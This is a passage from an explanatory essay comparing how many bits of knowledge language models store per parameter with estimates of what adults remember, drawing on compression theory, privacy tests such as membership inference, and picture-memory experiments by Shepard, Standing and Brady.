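# How much knowledge language models store in bits, compared with people

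## What does it mean to count knowledge in bits?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers of a neural network, and a large model has billions of them. Machine-learning researchers have tried to measure how much knowledge those parameters hold, as psychologists earlier tried to measure how much an adult remembers. Both groups count in bits, the unit of information theory. By one well-known estimate, an adult remembers about a billion bits in total. For models, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter when the training data was random. Comparing these figures takes care because "bits" can refer to what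 a memory contains, the most it could contain, or the size of the brain or file that holds it.

### Bits, alternatives and entropy

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how fast people take in and act on information, begins with the game of Twenty Questions. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of possibilities, so twenty questions can identify one thing among 2²⁰, or about a million. In general, identifying one of M equally likely possibilities takes log₂ M bits, which is the number of times you halve M to reach 1.

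The number of bits needed to specify a fact therefore depends on what else it might have been. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies with randomly chosen details. A birth date in these biographies is one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 combinations of month, day and year, so it takes about 16 bits. The birth city (one of 200) adds about 7.6 bits, the university (one of 300) 8.2, the major (one of 100) 6.6 and the employer (one of 263) 8.0. The city where the person works adds nothing, because it is always the location of the employer's headquarters and is therefore determined by the employer. Each biography comes to about 47 bits, excluding the person's name and pronoun.

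The number of bits in a fact hardly depends on the length of its wording. "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" has 37 characters, but a reader who already has the list of 300 universities needs only 8.2 bits to pick it out. The list also takes bits to store, but only once, however many people attended the universities on it. The number of bits doesn't depend on the fact's importance either. A passport number carries far more bits than a person's gender because there are more possible passport numbers.

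When the possibilities are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so an unlikely outcome carries more bits than a likely one. Entropy is the average number of bits per outcome, weighted by probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If each character of English text were picked at random from the 26 letters and the space, it would carry about 4.75 bits. Because English is so predictable, each character actually carries about 1 bit, a figure Zheng and Meister take from Claude Shannon's early work. A fast typist who hits ten keys a second therefore produces about 10 bits a second, compared with nearly 50 if the characters were random.

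### How a predictive model compresses text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training repeatedly and slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability. Each appearance of a particular fact or text in training is called an exposure.

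Any program that assigns probabilities in this way can also compress text. The standard method is arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with the four-letter text AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that interval among the possible second letters. After A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, and its share runs from 0.09 to 0.36. Two letters later, only a narrow interval remains, and the coder writes down a binary fraction inside it, in this case the seven digits 0101010. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers each letter by checking which share contains the number.

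The width of the final stretch is the product of the probabilities along the way, which is the probability the model gives the whole text. Each binary digit halves the range, so the number of digits needed is −log₂ of that probability, give or take a digit or two. This number is the text's codelength under the model. It is the sum of −log₂ of the probability the model gave each actual next token. Training reduces the same sum, which is why Delétang and colleagues describe ordinary language-model training as having a maximum-compression objective.

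A model can give a text a short codelength without having stored it. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip, a common compression program, reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 32.3% of their original size, while Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, reduced them to 8.9%. Some of Llama 2's saving may come from memorized Wikipedia text, but most of it could equally come from a good grasp of English. In the same experiments, Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format made for images. Chinchilla had almost certainly not memorized the photographs. Measuring how much a model has stored about a particular text therefore requires knowing how long the codelength would have been if the model had stored nothing about it.

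### A worked example

The information in random text can be calculated exactly. In the main experiment of Morris and colleagues, a computer generates each sequence by picking 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because the sequence has no grammar or subject matter to help predict it, a model that hasn't seen it needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it, however capable the model is.

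Suppose the trained model's codelength for one of these sequences is 100 bits. At a typical position, the model then gives the right token a probability of about one third, compared with 1 in 2,048 for blind guessing. Writing the sequence down without the model takes 704 bits, so the parameters must hold at least 604 bits about it. They may hold more, because a better way of using the same model might describe the sequence in fewer than 100 bits. Adding up the stored bits for every sequence in the training set gives the total, and dividing that by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

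Information theorists call this kind of difference mutual information. It is how much knowing one thing (here the trained model) reduces uncertainty about another (the training data). The textbook definition averages over all possible datasets. An experimenter has only one dataset and one model, so Morris and colleagues use the codelengths of the actual sequences instead.

Ordinary text has no known starting figure like 704. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and its 31-digit answer. Storing the answer as arbitrary digits would take about 103 bits, but a model that can multiply does not need to store them. They therefore count only the bits that the trained model saves beyond what a reference model, usually one trained on much more data, can already predict. They call this remainder unintended memorization, meaning the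 information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what general knowledge of the source would give.

### Content, capacity and hardware

The 604 bits in the example are stored content, meaning what a person or model holds now, as inferred from performance. Capacity is the most that a person, brain or model could hold. Raw size is the space a model's parameters take up on disk. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up around 32 gigabytes. A byte is 8 bits, so that is about 256 billion bits, or 32 for each parameter. That number depends on the format used to store the parameters. Storing each one in 16 bits halves the file, and Delétang and colleagues note that this barely affects performance. But the format does limit capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a model whose parameters take 8 bits each can't store more than 8 bits per parameter.

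The amount of training text also doesn't measure how much a model stored. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if its entire file were used to store them, it would have about a sixtieth of a bit for each.

Estimates for brains also vary widely. Zheng and Meister multiply roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by 5 bits of adjustable strength each to get a hardware capacity of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. They call this a vast overestimate of what a brain could hold, since it assumes that any combination of connections would make a working brain. They also calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. That is less than 4 gigabytes, and less than one ten-thousandth of the synapse figure. The billion-bit estimate of what adults actually remember is smaller still.

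Comparing the storage capacity of one side with the knowledge held by the other is misleading, and it can make either the brain or the model look larger. The brain's synapses can store 500 trillion bits, some 30,000 times the 16 billion bits of facts that an 8-billion-parameter model would hold at 2 bits per parameter. But the model's file takes up 256 billion bits, which is 256 times the billion bits that a person remembers.

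### Recognition and recall

Psychologists can't measure the codelength of a person's knowledge directly, so they infer what is stored from tests. In a recognition test, the person says whether they have seen an item before, or which of two items they have seen. In a recall test, they produce the item themselves. When the material is random, recall can be converted directly into bits. A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in any of about 2²²⁶ orders, so a memory champion who recites the order correctly has shown that they stored about 226 bits.

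Privacy researchers run closely related tests on models. Membership inference, which corresponds to recognition, is deciding whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest version computes the text's codelength and classifies the text as training data if the codelength is below a cutoff. Extraction corresponds to cued recall. It involves getting a model to reproduce training text, usually by supplying the beginning and letting the model continue.

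Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, tested existing models using the design of a 1967 experiment on human sentence memory by the psychologist Roger Shepard. He trained the models on 600 new sentences, paired each with a sentence the model had not seen, and counted the model as correct when the studied sentence had the lower loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. After one exposure, almost every model reached very high accuracy, well above that of Shepard's human subjects, although Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler. Recall was harder. No model came close to perfectly completing the sentences from their first halves after one exposure, and most needed three. Recall also faded sooner than recognition. When Orhan continued training one model on other material, its recall of studied strings of random words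 fell to chance after about ten updates, but it could still tell those strings from new ones. Morris and colleagues found cases in which they could extract nothing despite a membership-inference score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Counting bits explains why reconstructing a secret from a model is harder than telling whether a record was in its training data. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) treats both attacks as guessing games, with two possible answers for membership and M for a secret that has M possible values. Fano's inequality then gives the minimum information the model must leak for a guesser to reach a given accuracy. If all answers are equally likely, being right nine times in ten requires at least 0.53 bits for membership and 29.4 bits for a ten-digit number, which has ten billion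 possible values.

Picking out many old items from a stream of new ones takes more bits than a single choice between two answers, but still few. Computer scientists do it with fingerprints. A fixed rule scrambles each item into a short code, and the program stores only the codes. It mistakes a new item for an old one only if the new item's code matches a stored one. For a fixed list, *On the Optimal Time/Space Tradeoff for Hash Tables* (2021) gives the minimum as log₂(1/ε) bits per item, where ε is the acceptable rate of false alarms. If the list has to allow additions and deletions, Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou (2025) proved in *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* that the program needs at least about 1.44 more bits per item when ε is small. At one false alarm in a hundred, the minimum is about 6.6 bits per item for a fixed list and 8.1 for a changing one, whether each item is a word or an encyclopedia.

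The arithmetic for a table of fingerprints also applies to a language model. Suppose training reduces the codelength of the 704-bit sequence to 694 bits. The probabilities that a model gives to all possible sequences must add up to 1, so at most 2⁶⁹⁴ sequences can have a codelength of 694 bits or less. That is one in 1,024 of the 2⁷⁰⁴ possible sequences. A test that marks a sequence as studied if its codelength is 694 bits or less would therefore recognize the studied sequence and wrongly mark fewer than one in a thousand new ones, even though the model has stored only 10 bits about the studied sequence. Sampling from the model would almost never produce that sequence, because its probability is only 2⁻⁶⁹⁴.

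The same trade-off appears in Hopfield networks, a simple model of associative memory in which N units are all connected to one another. *Attractor Metabolic Networks* reports that such a network can fully recall about 0.138N patterns, whereas the number it can tell apart from new ones grows with N². Each pattern consists of N on-or-off values, so recalling 0.138N random patterns takes about 0.138N² bits. The stored information grows with N² whether the network holds a few patterns in full or a great many at a few bits each.

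Recognition takes more bits as the tolerance for false alarms shrinks. A fingerprint that lets through only one ten-digit number in ten billion has to be 33 bits long, which is as long as the number itself. Recognition then amounts to recall, because testing all ten billion candidates would reveal the number. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proved a general version of this. An attacker who can reconstruct training data can always determine membership. The reverse is not true in general, but it holds for an attacker who designs the data distribution, has a list of candidates to test, and has a sufficiently strict test. With 1,000 training examples and 10 million candidates, for instance, a false-alarm rate of around one in 100 million would usually leave only true members flagged. For the random 64-token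 sequences, the list would have 2⁷⁰⁴ entries, too many for anyone to test.

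## How many bits does an adult remember?

In *How Much do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated that people keep about a billion bits of learned information in long-term memory. Earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had reached 10²⁰ bits by counting every nerve impulse in a brain over a lifetime, and others had multiplied the number of synapses by a few bits each. Neither method measures what people remember, so Landauer used their scores on memory tests instead.

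He wanted a figure that was right to within a factor of ten. He thought that was enough to narrow down which physical parts of the brain store information, and to think about questions such as "How much would a robot need to know to match a person?"

### From test scores to bits per second

Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, compares memory to a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. An engineer measures a line by comparing what goes in with what comes out. Landauer measured memory the same way, using experiments by himself and other researchers. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music, then took tests minutes to days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory could earn credit.

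An intelligent person can get many such questions right without having seen the material, so Landauer often compared people who had studied it with people who hadn't, and counted only the difference as memory.

To estimate what people learned from a passage, we need to subtract what they could answer without reading it. Suppose, for example, that people who have read a passage correctly answer 90% of true/false questions about it, and people who haven't read it correctly answer 60%. If true and false are equally likely, answers that are right with probability p supply 1 − H(p) bits per question, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The readers' answers supply 0.53 bits per question and the others' supply 0.03, so reading the passage added about half a bit per question.

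Dividing the amount remembered by the time spent studying gave very nearly 2 bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, a minute of reading leaves 120 bits in memory.

Adults read nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of research on language and perception. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, the text carries about 20 bits a second, and the reader keeps roughly a tenth of that, or about 2 bits a second.

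Merkle argues that the result is fairly robust because it draws on many experimenters' work and doesn't depend on any one study's details. The agreement between words, pictures and music supports him. But in all of these experiments, people had new material in front of them and time set aside to take it in. Much of an ordinary day isn't like that, so the rate may not hold over a whole life.

### From a rate to a lifetime

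A person who is awake 16 hours a day for 70 years is awake for about 1.47 billion seconds. At 2 bits a second, they would learn about 2.9 billion bits, or some 370 megabytes. Merkle gives the lifetime total as somewhat over a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

The multiplication ignores forgetting over the years, since the tests came at most days after learning. A person would end up with a billion bits if they lost about two thirds of the 2.9 billion, or if they forgot nothing but learned at the full rate for only a third of their waking hours. Forgetting and slower learning could easily both play a part, and together they could bring the total down to a few hundred million. A billion bits is therefore a round number in the middle of a wide range, and it amounts to about 0.7 bits per second of waking life.

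Landauer also made an estimate from vocabulary. He used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, then worked out how many bits it would take to write down the sound of each word in a phonetic code. He got 30 to 50 bits a word, according to Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. They report that his various techniques, which included treating each recognized picture as a random code in memory, all pointed to a total on the order of a billion bits. The sounds of words can be only a small part of that total, since even 40,000 words at 50 bits each come to 2 million bits, or 0.2% of a billion.

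A rougher method gives a larger figure. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge*, a paper on how the brain might store knowledge, describes a calculation by Wolff that starts from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The average person knows only a small part of what is in the encyclopedia but knows many everyday things that aren't in it. Wolff assumed, without measuring either amount, that this everyday knowledge is about as large as the part of the encyclopedia the person doesn't know, which would make the encyclopedia's size a fair estimate of what they know. In compressed form, the encyclopedia fits on two CDs, which hold about 10 billion bits when full. That file also preserves the exact wording, which hardly any reader would remember, so the figure is weak evidence against a total of a billion bits.

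### What people remember and what they could remember

Hunter (1988) criticized Landauer's estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, which appeared in the same journal. Landauer (1988) gave his main answer in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

A billion bits is an estimate of how much people learn in a lifetime, and the brain may have room for far more. The estimate multiplies a learning rate by a length of time, so by the same method, someone who lived twice as long would learn twice as much. To estimate capacity, an experimenter would need evidence that people learn more slowly as their memories fill up, and the rate of 2 bits a second doesn't provide that evidence. Merkle still describes the result as "the actual functional capacity of human memory", though, and Mollica and Piantadosi also call it a functional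 capacity. The estimate also doesn't measure how well people reason with what they know.

The estimate also omits some of what people learn. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure the bit rate of learning to ride a bicycle or consider working memory, which holds what a person has in mind at the moment. Working memory would add little to a lifetime total, but physical skills could add more, since people spend years learning to walk, speak clearly, write by hand and drive.

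Innate knowledge is missing too, because the experiments measured only what people learned. Zheng and Meister calculate a generous upper limit for it from the human genome, which has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, six times the billion bits of learned information. Innate knowledge would reach this limit only if every base independently controlled some feature of the brain's wiring, but only a small fraction of the bases encode genes.

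### Ten bits a second as a ceiling

Zheng and Meister's rate of about 10 bits a second sets a ceiling on what a person can have learned in a waking life. They arrived at it by collecting measurements of typing, speaking, playing video games and other activities. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. For example, a typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

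The rate is low even when finger speed doesn't limit it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting to turn it, which works out to roughly 12 bits a second.

Memory contests are the closest match to Landauer's question. In one event, contestants study pages of random binary digits for five minutes and then write down as many as they can. The record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits a second. In another, they memorize a shuffled deck of cards and reproduce its order after a five-minute delay. The order takes 226 bits to specify, and the 2018 record holder memorized it in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits a second.

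The table shows what each rate would amount to over 1.47 billion waking seconds if the person forgot nothing.

| Activity | Bits per second | Total over a waking life |
|---|---|---|
| Studying material in Landauer's experiments | 2 | 2.9 billion bits |
| Memorizing binary digits (record) | 4.9 | 7.2 billion bits |
| Zheng and Meister's general figure | 10 | 15 billion bits |
| Memorizing a deck of cards (record) | 17.7 | 26 billion bits |
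| Reading English | 28–45 | 41–66 billion bits |

At 10 bits a second, the ceiling is about 15 billion bits, five times what people would learn at 2 bits a second. Ordinary people came within a factor of 2.5 of the record for binary digits, but the contest requires exact recall in the right order, while the experiments also gave credit for vague memories. Trained competitors set the records over a few seconds or minutes. No one could keep up that pace for a lifetime, so actual totals should be well below the ceiling.

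The ceiling is a rough estimate. The reading rate is three to four times higher, but it measures how fast people take in text, and they soon forget most of it. Estimates also differ for the same activity. Research on 17 languages put speech at 39 bits a second, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) found only about 13 in conversational English. That study used a language model to calculate how surprising each word was in context. Even 13 may be too high, because a listener can also use gestures and the surroundings to predict what comes next. If the rate were three times higher or lower, the lifetime ceiling would be 45 billion or 5 billion bits instead of 15 billion.

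Even a photographic memory does not seem to break the limit. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. They suppose that he draws 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, and gets every one right. He would then have remembered about 10,000 bits from a 45-minute flight, or about 4 bits a second.

A 1970 report described one person who could apparently combine two random-dot images, seen on different days, into a single picture with depth. Each image had 10,000 dots and was shown for two minutes, so the person would have memorized about 100 bits a second. No supporting reports have appeared since, and Zheng and Meister doubt the finding.

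The feeling of seeing a whole scene in rich detail is no better evidence of a higher rate. Vision is sharp only near the center of gaze, and dinner guests who close their eyes can describe surprisingly little of the table in front of them.

Unconscious learning is a more serious difficulty, because people might store information that they can't report. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their brains partly rewired to match. Learning the narrower range perfectly takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same statistics hold across the whole field of view, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each point. The argument is convincing for simple properties such as the angles of edges, but less so for the faces, voices and accents that people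 learn to recognize, because each is different and must be learned separately.

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarizes their view that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He called the argument for the limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

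Processing information quickly to control movement doesn't by itself imply a large memory. Someone who stumbles uses a great deal of information to regain their balance and has no need to keep it, though they may keep a slightly better way of balancing. The objection therefore doesn't raise the ceiling for facts and experiences, but how many bits learned physical skills take up remains unknown.

### Knowledge of a language

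Mollica and Piantadosi estimated one part of what people know, how English works. For each part of the language, they compared a child's uncertainty before learning it with an adult's uncertainty afterwards. The difference is the number of bits learned. They aimed only for the right order of magnitude and gave a best guess with a lower and an upper bound.

| Part of the language | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
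|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes (speech sounds) | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequency | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess of 12.5 million bits is about 1.5 megabytes. Learning that much by age 18 requires about 1,900 bits a day, which would take 16 minutes at Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second.

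A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes words, such as the /b/ and /p/ in "bat" and "pat". One cue that separates these two is when the voice starts relative to the opening of the lips. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that a child starts by treating every timing from −200 to 200 milliseconds as equally likely. An adult expects a much narrower range. For sounds like /b/, the adult has learned 5 bits, equivalent to making the range 32 times smaller. At 5 bits per cue and three cues per phoneme, 50 phonemes take 750 bits.

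For word forms, Mollica and Piantadosi calculated how well simple statistical models predict the sounds in a word. A model based only on how common each sound is needs 43 bits a word, which falls within Landauer's range of 30 to 50. Models that use more of the neighboring sounds need 33, 24 and then 16 bits. They expected the number to keep falling and chose 10 bits, which makes 400,000 bits for a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. They assumed that storing the model itself takes a negligible number of bits. That is doubtful for the most detailed model, because they trained it on the same word list and it may have stored part of the list. But even at 43 bits a word, the total would be only 1.7 million bits.

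To measure knowledge of word frequency, they asked 251 people online which of two words was more common, and 76.6% of the answers were right. They explained the errors by supposing that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits a word, and answer wrongly when both words are on the same level. But someone who guesses between two words on the same level will be right half the time. Allowing for that, the same score implies about two levels and 1 bit a word, which is the lower bound in the table.

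The estimate for syntax comes from counting the ways to group the words of a sentence into pairs, pairs of pairs, and so on. In "Bill met John", the verb belongs with "John", while in "Jill's sister cried" the first two words belong together. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so knowing the right one takes 1 bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 groupings, so it takes about 14 bits. The total for 111 textbook sentences, chosen to cover the interesting constructions of English, was 697 bits.

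The syntax figure covers only how words are grouped. It does not include, for instance, the knowledge that "sister" is a noun or that a verb must agree with its subject. Even if the true figure were a hundred times larger, it would still be under 70,000 bits, far less than the estimate for word forms.

### Testing the estimate for meanings

Meanings make up 96% of the total because Mollica and Piantadosi assign 300 bits to the meaning of each word, compared with 10 for its sound and 2 for its frequency. They picture meanings as regions in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Someone who has never heard the word "accordion" knows only that its meaning is somewhere in the space. After learning the word, they can place its meaning in a small region, though they may be unsure whether a concertina counts as one.

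The number of bits learned about a word depends on how much smaller its region is than the whole space. They took 10,000 random nouns from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. They used the distance from a word to its near neighbors as the width of its region, r, and the distance to distant or typical words as the width of the space, R. Their formula, ½ log₂(R/r), gave between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension, and they settled on 1. They took the number of dimensions, 300, from later work by Landauer and Susan Dumais on representing word meanings. The result is 40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit, or 12 million bits.

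Mollica and Piantadosi's formula contains an error that halves the result. They treat each region as a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose width, measured as a standard deviation, is R before learning and r after. The entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Subtracting the entropy after learning from the entropy before gives ½ log₂(R²/r²), which equals log₂(R/r). They got half as much because they wrote σ in place of σ² in the formula for many dimensions. For example, a learner who narrows a dimension to a quarter of its original width should gain 2 bits, the same as from choosing one of four equal parts, but the published formula gives 1 bit.

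The error is in both the published paper and the preprint, *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, although both use σ² correctly for phonemes. With the correction, the range becomes 1 to 4 bits per dimension. The best guess for meanings doubles to 24 million bits, and the upper bound becomes 80 million. On the paper's own assumptions, the best guess for the total is then about 24.5 million bits, or 3 megabytes instead of the familiar 1.5. This is not a large change for an estimate meant to be right within a factor of ten.

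The assumptions leave more room for error. Multiplying by 300 is valid only if the dimensions are independent, so that knowing a word's position on some of them doesn't help to predict the others, but word meanings overlap a great deal. Someone who learns that a terrier is a kind of dog immediately knows that it is an animal, has four legs and can bark, and needs extra bits only for what distinguishes terriers from other dogs. Mollica and Piantadosi tried to avoid this double counting for syntax by choosing sentences with little structure in common, but they didn't adjust for it in meanings. However, they note that a word's meaning may be much more precise than the distance to its nearest neighbor implies, which would make their estimate too low.

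The blog post *How much information is in a language?* raises a different objection, that the calculation includes no bits for the dimensions themselves. A learner has to know what each dimension represents before they can place a word on it. The learner would need to store this only once, as with the list of universities in the biography experiments.

For the lower bound, which doesn't use dimensions, Mollica and Piantadosi imagine a child who is born with 40,000 concepts and only has to work out which word goes with which. The first word could match any of the 40,000 concepts, so learning it takes 15.3 bits. Each later word has fewer concepts left to choose from, so the total is log₂(40,000!), or 553,809 bits. This is about 22 times smaller than their best guess, although they describe the two as surprisingly close, and 43 times smaller than the corrected figure.

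The gap comes from different assumptions about what a child already knows. Learning the word "accordion" takes about 14 bits if the child already has the concept, but hundreds if the child has to form it. *How much information is in a language?* argues that people need language to form many concepts. That may be true of "mortgage" but not of "water" or "red", so the number of bits needed to learn a word probably varies widely.

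Even the corrected total of 24.5 million bits is only about 2.5% of a billion bits. The two estimates are compatible because Mollica and Piantadosi counted what people know about English, not what they have learned by using it. The 24.5 million bits include knowledge of the word "capital" but not of what the capital of Peru is. They also left out some knowledge of the language itself, including which words tend to follow one another (which a language model learns directly), how tone of voice affects meaning, and how particular people speak.

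## What do picture-memory experiments show?

Part of the evidence for Landauer's estimate of a billion bits came from experiments in which people looked at a long series of pictures and later tried to tell them from new ones. After seeing thousands of pictures for a few seconds each, people can pick out the old picture in most pairs of one old and one new. Turning their scores into bits is difficult, though, because a person can recognize a picture while remembering little of what was in it.

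### From 612 pictures to 10,000

Most of these experiments use a forced-choice test. The experimenter pairs a picture from the series with a new one, called a foil, and the viewer says which they saw before. Someone who remembers nothing will be right half the time.

In 1967, Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each and tested their recognition immediately afterwards. They chose correctly 98% of the time, according to Standing's *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973). Similar tests gave 90% for single words and 88% for short sentences, the material that Orhan's experiment on language models later imitated.

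Standing tested how the number of pictures people remember grows with the number they see. He collected 11,000 slides, mostly color snapshots, and showed separate groups of five students sets of 20 to 10,000 slides, for five seconds each. The largest set took five days to show.

The students who saw 10,000 pictures chose correctly in 83% of pairs. A guess between two pictures is right half the time, so students who chose wrongly in 17% of pairs were probably guessing in 34%. Standing therefore estimated that they remembered the other 66%, or 6,600 pictures. They did as well on pictures from the first day as on pictures from the last.

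He found no upper limit on the number of pictures people could remember. Each doubling of the number shown multiplied the number remembered by about 1.9. Two days after seeing 1,000 items of one kind, students remembered about 615 if the items were words, 770 if they were ordinary pictures and 880 if they were striking pictures, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth. One student who took the tests separately, a gifted mathematician with almost no mental imagery, remembered only about 250 of 1,000 ordinary pictures.

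### Testing for detail

Standing drew his foils at random from the same varied collection as the pictures in the series. A student who remembered only seeing a wedding could therefore reject a foil that showed a beach. *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) made the test harder. Fourteen adults looked at 2,500 objects for three seconds each, in a five-and-a-half-hour session. Nearly every object was of a different kind. In the test, the foil was either a new kind of object, another object of the same kind, or the same object in a different state or pose. The viewers didn't know in advance which objects would be tested or how the foils would differ.

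*Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* (Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues, 2017) adapted the experiment for 48 children aged four and six. The children watched a stream of 116 images, 100 of which appeared only once, and clapped whenever a picture appeared twice in a row. Nobody asked them to remember anything. Each child then chose between an old picture and a new one (the foil) 50 times, always with the same kind of foil.

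| Foil | Adults | Six-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of object | 92.5% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Another object of the same kind | 87.6% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Same object in another state or pose | 87.2% | 87.8% | 86.3% |

The children scored about as high as the adults, but they had far fewer pictures to remember and were tested only minutes later. Each percentage for the children comes from a group of eight, too few to detect small differences between the age groups.

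The adults also pressed a key whenever they noticed a picture repeating during the series. They caught 96% of the repeats and pressed the key for only 1.3% of new pictures. The 96% overstates how well they remembered pictures over longer gaps, because more than three quarters of the repeats came after 63 or fewer other pictures, and the adults caught almost all of those. When 1,023 other pictures had come in between, which took about two hours, they caught about 80%.

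### Landauer's random codes

To convert scores like these into bits, Landauer assumed that memory stores a random b-bit code for each picture. A foil can be mistaken for a picture in the series only if its code happens to match that of one of the n pictures.

There are 2ᵇ possible codes, so the foil avoids the code of any one old picture with probability 1 − 1/2ᵇ. It avoids all n of them with probability (1 − 1/2ᵇ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−n/2ᵇ) when there are many codes. If the foil's code is not on record, the viewer chooses correctly. If it is, both pictures seem familiar, and the viewer guesses and is wrong half the time. This gives:

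accuracy = 1 − ½ (1 − e^(−n/2ᵇ))

For 2,500 pictures, Brady and colleagues calculated a code length of 13.8 bits, which allows about 14,300 different codes. With n/2ᵇ at 0.175, a foil's code matches none of the recorded codes 84% of the time. The viewer guesses on the other 16% of pairs and gets half of them wrong, for a score of 92%. Getting the exact score of 92.5% would take 13.9 bits.

To reject foils that differed only in detail, a viewer must store more bits per picture. The series contained only one teacup, for example, so a viewer shown two teacups has to tell the foil from a single old picture. If the viewer has kept 2 extra bits about which teacup it was, a different teacup will match those bits a quarter of the time. The viewer then has to guess and is wrong half the time, which means one error in every eight pairs and a score of 87.5%. The same reasoning gives 2 more bits for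 the object's state. Brady and colleagues added these 4 bits to get 17.8 bits per picture, or 44,500 bits (about 5.6 kilobytes) for all 2,500 pictures. If the two kinds of detail overlapped by half, the figure would be 16.8 bits per picture.

Ferrara and colleagues applied the formula to the children's choices between different kinds of objects and got 10.4 bits per picture. They found it striking that this was close to the adult figure. But both figures depend heavily on the number of pictures in the experiment. To keep the same accuracy when the number of pictures doubles, the code must be 1 bit longer, because there are twice as many old codes that a foil's code could match. The formula would also give 10.4 bits for adults who saw 100 pictures and scored as the children did.

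If memory used codes of a fixed length, experiments with different numbers of pictures would all give the same length. Brady and colleagues cite as support Landauer's results of 10.0 bits for 20 pictures and 10.2 bits for 400. But applying the formula to all of Standing's results for ordinary pictures gives lengths that don't agree as closely.

| Pictures shown | Correct choices | Pictures remembered | Code length (bits) |
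|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.0% | 20 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 95.5% | 36 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 90 | 9.9 |
| 200 | 91.5% | 166 | 10.1 |
| 400 | 85.8% | 286 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 88.5% | 770 | 11.9 |
| 4,000 | 81.1% | 2,490 | 13.0 |
| 10,000 | 83.0% | 6,600 | 14.6 |

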